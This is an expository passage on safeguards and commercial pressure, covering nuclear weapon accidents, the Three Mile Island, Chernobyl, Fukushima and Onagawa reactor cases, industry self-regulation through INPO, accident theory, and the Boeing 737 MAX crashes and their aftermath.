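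The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Excluding the 14 accidents without a capsule in place, two that involved only components and one whose details remain secret, there were 15 in which a complete weapon may have been at risk. If each had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, 50,000 times the limit that Walske set, the chance of getting through all 15 without one would still have been about 46% (0.95^15). Including the minor incidents adds little evidence. Even if all 1,200 weapons in the study from the 1970s had been through a severe accident, the absence of a nuclear explosion would rule out only a risk above roughly one in 400, at 95% confidence. Confirming a risk of one in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

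Engineers have to rely on analysis and tests of parts, and these can be wrong. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate a detonation in three dimensions instead of two. The simulations showed that accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk for some warheads than anyone had thought. The House Armed Services Committee's panel concluded that nobody could physically confirm odds as low as one in a million for every possible accident. It still thought such targets were useful, because trying to meet them shows designers where the largest dangers are.

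The National Security Archive holds that the world has been lucky. This is most convincing for the decade from 1958 to 1968, when bombers carried sealed weapons on routine flights and protection could depend on a single switch. It is less convincing for the early bombs, whose capsules were kept apart from the explosive. For weapons with strong and weak links, the accident record provides little evidence either way, because hardly any of them have been in a serious accident. Stevens, who spent three decades on the problem, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

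## Nuclear reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Accidents have tested the safeguards of power reactors far more severely than those of modern warheads. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 destroyed reactor fuel, and investigators could see afterwards which barriers had held.

A reactor produces heat through a controlled chain reaction. Operators can stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the fuel will melt without cooling. Three barriers normally separate this material from the public: metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and a gas-tight containment around the reactor.

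### Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the first accident. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of a reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. The valve stuck open, but an instrument in the control room indicated that it had closed. No gauge measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which looked high enough. To keep that tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

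The containment building held, and Eisenbud (1989) reported that the contaminated water stayed inside the plant's buildings. Gases escaped through the ventilation stack because some of the cooling water had reached buildings outside the containment. The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. According to the NRC, nobody at the site boundary could have received more than 100 millirem, roughly a year of natural radiation in the area.

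The containment building was only part of the reason so little radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island. Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* reproduces a passage that puts the iodine in the core at 64 million curies, of which fewer than 20 escaped, partly because of iodine's chemistry. But the containment did work while the operators misunderstood what was happening, as one would expect from Weinberg's case for devices. American regulators would not license a large power reactor without a containment, so utilities built them under a common rule rather than each deciding to do so out of prudence.

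### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry off heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so when more water boiled, the power could rise and boil still more. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble. The coefficient's size depended on the fuel and the position of the control rods.

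*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reconstructs what happened on 26 April 1986. The operators were preparing to test a turbine and generator at a reactor power of 700 megawatts. The power fell to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear, and they could raise it again only to 200. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, but they went ahead with the test. As the turbine slowed, so did the four cooling pumps it was driving, and more water turned to steam. Then the emergency rods began to move into the core. Each rod had graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing section, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The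 power surged and burst many of the channels that held the fuel, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which tore open the remaining channels.

The RBMK had no full containment. Separate compartments enclosed different parts of the reactor, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst channels. A stronger building might not have survived the Chernobyl explosion either, so the more important missing safeguard was a shutdown system that always reduced the power.

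Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod defect in 1983, and the chief designer then told the other RBMK plants about it. The common claim that the Soviet authorities hid the defect from the operators is therefore too simple. The designer promised changes but made none, and the plants never adopted the precautions he recommended. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An operator complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that the emergency system could do the opposite of what it was designed to do. The writer had an interest in clearing the staff, but both accounts can be true, since the plants could have received the warning without adding it to the operators' instructions.

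The operators had a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 control rods must remain in the core, which they believed was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They had trouble knowing whether they were following it, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

In 1986 Soviet experts put almost all the blame for Chernobyl on the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found their explanation plausible. Six years later the advisers put less of the blame on the operators. They concluded that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule, and called it "reprehensible" that the defect in the control rods had gone uncorrected for so long. They still condemned the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for.

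Remedies existed, and Soviet engineers applied them after the Chernobyl accident. They added neutron absorbers, increased the fuel's enrichment, made the control rods insert faster and displayed the missing figure in the control room. Some of this only restored what the plants had once had, because new RBMK cores came with fixed absorbers that the designers had allowed operators to remove as the fuel aged. Soviet plants faced pressure to meet production targets even without commercial rivals, and the advisers found the regulator too weak to resist it.

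### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shut down the three reactors that were running at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, describe what followed. The plant lost its outside power, and its diesel generators started. About 40 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the site and disabled 12 of the 13 generators, most of which stood in basements. Batteries kept some equipment going for about eight more hours, and the staff wired up car batteries to read their instruments. Over the next three days the reactors lost cooling one after another, and their fuel melted. Hydrogen exploded at the first of them about a day after the earthquake.

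The table gives releases to the air in petabecquerels (PBq). One PBq is a million billion radioactive decays per second. The Chernobyl and Fukushima figures come from an official French comparison, ASNR's *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires de Tchernobyl et de Fukushima*. A millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
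|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Held | None around the whole reactor | Leaked, but kept most of the material in |
| Noble gases | About 370 PBq | About 6,500 PBq (xenon-133 alone) | About 7,300 PBq (xenon-133 alone) |
| Iodine-131 | Under 0.0011 PBq | About 1,760 PBq | About 120 PBq |
| Share of the core's iodine-131 | Under 0.0001% | About 60% | About 2% |
| Average dose in the first year | 0.01 mSv (two million people nearby) | About 50 mSv (evacuees) | 0.05 to 6 mSv (evacuees) |

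Noble gases such as xenon disperse quickly. Iodine does more harm, because it passes into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Fukushima released slightly more xenon than Chernobyl but only about a fifteenth as much iodine. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, gives a wider range of 100 to 500 PBq for Fukushima's iodine and estimates that the plant released about a fifth as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl. According to the committee, as cited by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, Fukushima's containments retained most of the radioactive material from the molten fuel, whereas the explosion at Chernobyl exposed the core to the air.

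Japan was also lucky with the wind, which carried about four-fifths of the airborne caesium out over the Pacific. Even so, about 118,000 people had to leave their homes. About 340,000 had to leave after Chernobyl, where ASNR records 28 deaths from acute radiation sickness among the workers. ASNR also says the radiation caused a large share of the 19,000 later thyroid cancers in people who were children or adolescents at the time.

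TEPCO could have built the Fukushima plant on higher ground. The site was originally a bluff about 30 metres above the sea, but the company cut it down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and put the reactors closer to bedrock. The first design assumed a tsunami of 3.122 metres, the height measured nearby in 1960. Later studies raised this to 5.7 metres. In 2008 TEPCO tried two other assumptions about earthquakes, one of them based on a tsunami that flooded the region in 869, and obtained heights between 8.4 and 10.2 metres. It set these results aside as needing more research. TEPCO revised the design height to 6.1 metres in 2009 and reported this to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

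The warning of 10.2 metres was more serious than its small margin above the level of the site suggests, because, as Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out, a long wave can run up a vertical wall to more than twice its own height. In their view, TEPCO treated a tsunami like water rising in a bathtub. They calculate that generators six metres above the base of the plant would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The US National Research Council was less sure that raising the generators, batteries and switches would have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare this argument to that of a driver who follows too closely and says his brakes might have failed anyway. The comparison is fair, since doubt about how well the remedy would have worked does not excuse TEPCO's failure to try it.

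### Onagawa and the same wave

The best evidence about Fukushima comes from Onagawa, a nuclear plant owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company. Onagawa was 123 kilometres from the epicentre, about 60 kilometres closer than Fukushima Daiichi, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) describes the difference in shaking as negligible. The two plants had the same type of reactor, dated from the same period and had the same regulator, according to the Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014). Yet Onagawa reached a safe cold shutdown and released no radioactive material, Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014) report. UN News' *Japanese nuclear plant ‘remarkably undamaged’ in earthquake* (2012) reports that international inspectors found it "remarkably undamaged".

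Synolakis and Kânoğlu give figures for four plants that the tsunami reached.

| Plant | Tsunami it was prepared for | Tsunami in 2011 | Height of the site | Outside power lines left | Diesel generators left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | About 13 m | 14.8 m | 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | About 13 m | 10 to 13 m | 0 of 6 | 1 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | About 9 m | 12 m | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 |
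| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | About 5 m | 8 m | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Every reactor that kept some source of power avoided a meltdown. At Daiichi, the one generator that survived may have stood three metres higher than those that failed. It supplied the fifth and sixth reactors, whose fuel stayed intact. Tokai Daini had a narrow escape. Its owner had finished a new wall around the seawater pumps on 9 March, two days before the tsunami.

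Tohoku Electric chose the height of the Onagawa nuclear plant's site in about 1968. A committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded that the largest likely tsunami was about three metres. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights nobody knew, and it settled on 14.8 metres. *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster* repeats a more heroic account from a newspaper profile, in which Yanosuke Hirai pressed for 14.8 metres almost alone while colleagues thought 12 would be enough. NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say* identifies him as the company's vice-president. Whoever deserves the credit, the extra height kept the site above the 2011 tsunami. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, to 13.8 metres, and the tsunami reached about 13. A site at 12 metres would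 have sunk to 11 and been under about two metres of water.

Onagawa's high ground protected it from the tsunami regardless of what its staff did that day, so its survival is evidence for engineering. Fukushima could have had the same protection. TEPCO's site was originally higher than Tohoku Electric's finished site at Onagawa, but TEPCO dug it down. The plants fared differently because their managers made different decisions about how high to build.

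Coordination between the companies that ran Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi explains little, since they sold electricity in different regions and did not compete. They even used the same method for estimating tsunamis, which Japan's society of civil engineers published in 2002. It divided the coast into segments and assumed a largest earthquake for each, based on past events. The method gave estimated tsunami heights of 13.6 metres at Onagawa and 5.7 metres at Daiichi, so the shared standard left Daiichi exposed. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that good practice was to assume that the largest known earthquake could strike anywhere along such a coast. The regulator could have required this, but the Japanese parliament's inquiry found that the same bureaucracy both promoted and policed nuclear power.

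A better safety culture may explain why Onagawa fared better than Fukushima Daiichi, as many writers argue, but the plants faced similar tsunamis after their designers had received different warnings. Onagawa's engineers planned around the Sanriku earthquakes, including one in 1896 whose tsunami killed 22,000 people, whereas TEPCO's first design assumed a wave of three metres. Local memory might have made any company cautious at Onagawa. The plant's final margin was also only about 80 centimetres, so a slightly larger tsunami would have flooded that site too.

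### Operators as hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realized that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the NRC describes as the industry's own "policing" group.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each American plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches the operators at work for a couple of weeks and compares them with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn each other's at a private annual meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing. The companies also insure their plants through a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers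 the grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls this arrangement "communitarian regulation" and argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, an industry can regulate itself remarkably well. The companies were hostages in the sense that each might lose plants worth billions of dollars because of another company's mistake, so each had a selfish interest in the others' competence.

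This may have worked for American utilities because they shared a hazard, like the AI companies in Gan's model, but were not racing for a prize. At the time, most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by a state commission, so a company could warn its neighbour about a faulty valve without losing customers.

Peer pressure also needed a regulator behind it. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Critics thought the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving in to industry pressure and requiring essentially no safety improvements.

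### Fewer shutdowns and what they measure

The usual evidence for INPO's success is the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a reactor's protection system stops it because something has gone wrong. By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. Fewer shutdowns are good in themselves, because each one requires the safety systems to work and can begin a longer chain of failures, as one did at Three Mile Island.

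INPO's contribution is uncertain. Every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. In the same years, the NRC demanded better equipment and training and eventually placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The reactors' early problems also subsided, engineers adjusted protection systems that had shut reactors down unnecessarily, and owners closed some of the worst performers. Later, competition in electricity markets gave companies a strong financial reason to keep reactors running.

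A reactor that rarely shuts down may still be dangerous. Before 2011, Japanese reactors had some of the lowest rates of unplanned shutdown in the world. Yet in 2002, TEPCO's chief executive and four other senior executives resigned after an inquiry revealed that the company had falsified 29 maintenance documents. In the same year, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The regulator, the NRC, had wanted the inspection done several weeks earlier, but the owner had persuaded it to let the reactor keep running, and those weeks counted as a success when measured by shutdowns.

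The absence of another meltdown is more direct evidence, but it is limited. In 1985 an NRC commissioner, quoted by POGO, said the Commission put the chance of another severe American accident within twenty years at about 50%. No American power reactor has melted down since. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of no meltdown from 1985 to 2026 would still have been about 24% (0.5 to the power of 41/20). American reactors probably did become safer, but four decades without a meltdown cannot show by how much.

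Operators in other countries copied the idea after Chernobyl and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members included TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima. The association's reviewers mostly examined how staff ran a plant, and gave much less attention to whether its site was safe. Even a perfect grade for operations would not have protected the Fukushima generators that were in a basement beside the sea from flooding.

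### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies in two ways. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not intend and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly brings on the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact in simple ways, while a university is complex but its mistakes spread slowly. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

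Perrow argued that extra safeguards don't remove the problem, because each adds parts that can fail or interact with the others. He thought better management couldn't remove it either. Operators need to follow drilled procedures without debate when events move fast, but they need freedom to improvise when something unforeseen happens, and no organization can fully provide both. He concluded that the world should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

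Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley replied by studying organizations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, the operators of an electric grid and the crews of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft land every minute or so on a crowded deck full of fuel and explosives, and many of the crew are teenagers on their first voyage, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, spare people and equipment, and the habit of treating small errors as warnings. Orders normally come from the top, but the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing if he sees a danger. These organizations therefore switch between central and local control, which Perrow said they could not combine.

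The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, since the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never caused an accidental war. He nevertheless found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which passed to other airfields. At one in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

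Some of the dangers Sagan found came from safeguards. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been monitoring an early-warning radar so that commanders would know if an attack destroyed it. If the crash had set off one of its bombs, the explosion could have destroyed the radar and the bomber, and commanders who lost contact with both might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. Sagan also found that officers often explained failures away or hid them from their superiors, so the organization learned less from its mistakes than the Berkeley researchers would have expected.

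Sagan thought the records supported Perrow more strongly. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organizations achieved very good results and had never promised that good organization would prevent every accident. That concession makes the theories difficult to separate, since both now predict a small number of serious accidents. A history of near misses without a catastrophe fits either theory, because Perrow's followers can attribute it to luck and the Berkeley group can point out that somebody caught each error in time.

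The reactor accidents help a little more in distinguishing between the two theories. Three Mile Island fits Perrow's closely, because small faults combined in a way that trained operators could not make out. But his theory predicts that accidents will happen, not how much harm they will do, and the harm was kept small by a concrete shell that worked whether or not the operators understood the fault. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, the decisive weaknesses were already known. Designers had written to the plants about the control rods, and TEPCO had calculated that higher waves were possible. More conscientious organizations could have acted on those warnings, and Onagawa's owner did prepare for a tsunami, though it understood the danger no better than TEPCO did. This supports La Porte and Roberts's view of what organizations can achieve.

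Fukushima also supports Perrow's and Sagan's doubts about spare equipment. Spare generators, like the strong links in a warhead, multiply the protection only if they fail independently. Most of the generators at Fukushima were in the path of the same flood, and adding another in the same basement would not have helped.

Sagan is most convincing on why organizations fail to act on warnings. The Soviet designers and TEPCO's managers had no rival to beat. They would have lost money or electricity immediately by acting on the warning, and if it worked, no one would have seen the benefit. INPO's grades and premiums partly address this problem by making neglect expensive before an accident, but only for faults that its inspectors look for.

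## The Boeing 737 MAX: commercial pressure and a missing safeguard

Unlike the operators of Chernobyl and Fukushima, the American aircraft maker Boeing was competing with a rival, the European company Airbus. Boeing's 737 MAX, a revised version of a 1960s airliner, entered service in May 2017 to compete with a new Airbus model. On 29 October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

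### From Airbus's orders to a revised 737

The main account of the decisions behind the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report rests on Boeing's own emails and meeting notes, which are hard to dismiss as partisan.

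In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably build an entirely new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July 2011 American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, a model Boeing had not yet formally approved. Boeing announced the new model in August, with commitments for 496 aircraft.

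One analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and re-engining about $3 billion. Boeing had the money for a new design, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, but it was short of time because a new aircraft would have arrived years after the A320neo.

Boeing kept the old 737 airframe, which sits low to the ground, so it had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to correct the change in certain flight conditions.

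Another selling point was that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, whereas an airline that changed to Airbus would have to retrain its crews. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s. Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for it. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so the discount would have cut that profit by about 7 to 8%. The programme's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

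### How one sensor could push the nose down

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the air flowing towards it. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When the angle was high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its body, but MCAS used only one at a time.

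If that sensor read much too high, MCAS pushed the nose down as though the aircraft were close to a stall. The pilots could raise the nose again, but MCAS could push it back down as long as the false reading remained. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that the same reading could also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which made the fault harder to recognize. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

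Two cockpit switches could stop MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the nose down, by cutting electric power to the stabilizer. A crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, after a mechanic installed a faulty refurbished sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit had recognized the problem and told them what to do. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, and the next crew flew without that information.

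Comparing the two sensors would have been a much better defence. Software cannot determine which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, but it can keep MCAS from moving the stabilizer when they disagree. In a hypothetical case where each sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000, MCAS would misfire at that rate if it relied on one sensor. If it required both to agree and they failed independently, it would misfire on one flight in 10 billion. MCAS would then be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000, but hardly any of those would come near a stall. A shared cause of failure, such as ice on both sensors, would reduce the benefit, as with the generators at Fukushima.

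Boeing knew how to design software that used both angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors. Other software on the MAX was supposed to compare them and show the pilots an "AOA Disagree" alert if their readings differed. Boeing had also built a two-sensor version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS on the MAX was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing sold the aircraft with that weakness.

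Instead, the design relied on pilots to recognize a false activation and react quickly. FAA guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents, and the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer at low speeds without repeating its analysis of what could fail. The chief engineer who approved the change later said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

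The Indonesian investigators concluded that design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance combined to cause the crash, according to Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their finding that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response "turned out to be incorrect". Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, though some commentators put more of the blame on the pilots. Lion Air's maintenance was poor. Its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. But a two-sensor check would have protected the passengers from that mechanic's mistake, whether or not the pilots had heard of MCAS.

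### What the pressure changed

The committee documented several safeguards that Boeing could have provided.

| Safeguard | Was it available? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | Yes, each MAX already had two | Boeing delivered MCAS with one |
| Alert when the sensors disagree | Yes, it was a standard feature of the certified design | It did not work on more than 80% of the fleet |
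| Calculated airspeed, as a check on the measured speed | Yes, Boeing's 787 had it | Managers rejected it in 2013 |
| Modern alerting system that helps pilots rank several warnings | Yes, it had been common in new designs since 1982 | The FAA granted an exception |
| Description of MCAS in the pilots' manual | Yes | Boeing removed it in 2016 with the FAA's approval |

The evidence that commercial pressure caused these omissions varies in strength. It is direct for the airspeed check, which managers rejected because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that the modern alerting system would be impractical and too expensive.

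The evidence about what Boeing disclosed about MCAS is also strong. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. A year later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. Prosecutors later charged him with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

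The alert was faulty because of a mistake in a supplier's software, which made it work only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing missed the error in tests in 2015. Pressure better explains what followed. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, decided to postpone the repair until 2020, and prepared a notice to airlines that it never sent. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that did not work.

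The evidence that commercial pressure led to the reliance on a single sensor is more circumstantial. The committee's findings show that an engineer questioned this reliance, but not that anyone left out a comparison between two sensors to save money. Commercial pressure probably contributed through Boeing's wish to make MCAS look minor. Boeing never classified the system as critical to safety. That classification would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA, which might have exposed the flaw.

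### Certification by Boeing's own employees

Certification should protect a careful manufacturer from a careless competitor. Boeing and Airbus both need a certificate before airlines can fly their aircraft, so neither can gain a lead by omitting something the rules require. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, called "authorized representatives", who act for the regulator while Boeing pays their salaries.

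The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to look after the FAA's interests. One representative agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the test pilot's slow reaction, but none reported it to the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

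Delegation was only part of the problem, because the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until January 2019, after the first crash, and its draft review found no breach of its regulations. The committee reasoned that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and crash twice in five months, the rules were defective. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a common rule to remove release pressure. A rule removes the reward for omitting what it requires, but companies still have a reason to omit everything else and to present a new system so that fewer requirements apply.

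The rush to compete with the A320neo cannot be the whole explanation for the MAX's problems, because an entirely new aircraft might have had similar trouble. Boeing's 787 was a new design, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. American accident investigators found weak FAA oversight, faulty safety assumptions and representatives who had missed critical defects.

### Five months between the crashes

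On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. According to FlightGlobal, the agency finished a risk analysis on 3 December, based on an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco News, 2019) reported that the agency predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years without a fix. The expected death toll was more than 2,900.

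The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, defended this decision a year later by pointing to the directive. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years, 15.4 accidents amount to one every 14,000 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, a few hundred aircraft flew for a little over four months, or roughly 100 aircraft-years. On those figures, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%, which may help to explain the officials' confidence.

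The FAA's estimate was probably far too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to follow the directive and react within ten seconds. Of the three crews who faced the fault in these events, two crashed, and the other had a third pilot to help. Three crews are a tiny sample, but two failures would be very unlikely if only one crew in 100 failed. In January 2019, two months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing was still arguing that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS.

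### Grounding, redesign and lawsuits

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its remaining MAX aircraft on the day of the crash. Regulators followed over the next three days.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Flights could resume |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | January 2023 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
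| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Regulators usually trust the judgement of the country that certified an aircraft, but most of them grounded the MAX before the FAA did, even though Boeing's chief executive was publicly insisting that it was safe. They had not agreed to act together. Because each could decide independently, they protected passengers when the FAA had failed to.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020 the company also recommended simulator training for pilots, which it had tried to avoid since 2011.

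The criminal case lasted much longer, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) recounts. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with defrauding the government but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Under a new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, and an appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026.

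Boeing has settled nearly all the families' claims confidentially. It accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, so the few trials have concerned only the amount of compensation. A jury awarded $28.45 million in November 2025. Another awarded $49.5 million in May 2026, according to KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026). CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reported a third award, of $29 million, in August. That left two cases from the Ethiopian crash, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*. The last Lion Air case had ended in February. Airlines have found it harder to win in court. A jury rejected the Polish carrier LOT's claim for $250 million in lost income, according to Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding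 lawsuit* (2026).

### Why competition has not made flying more dangerous

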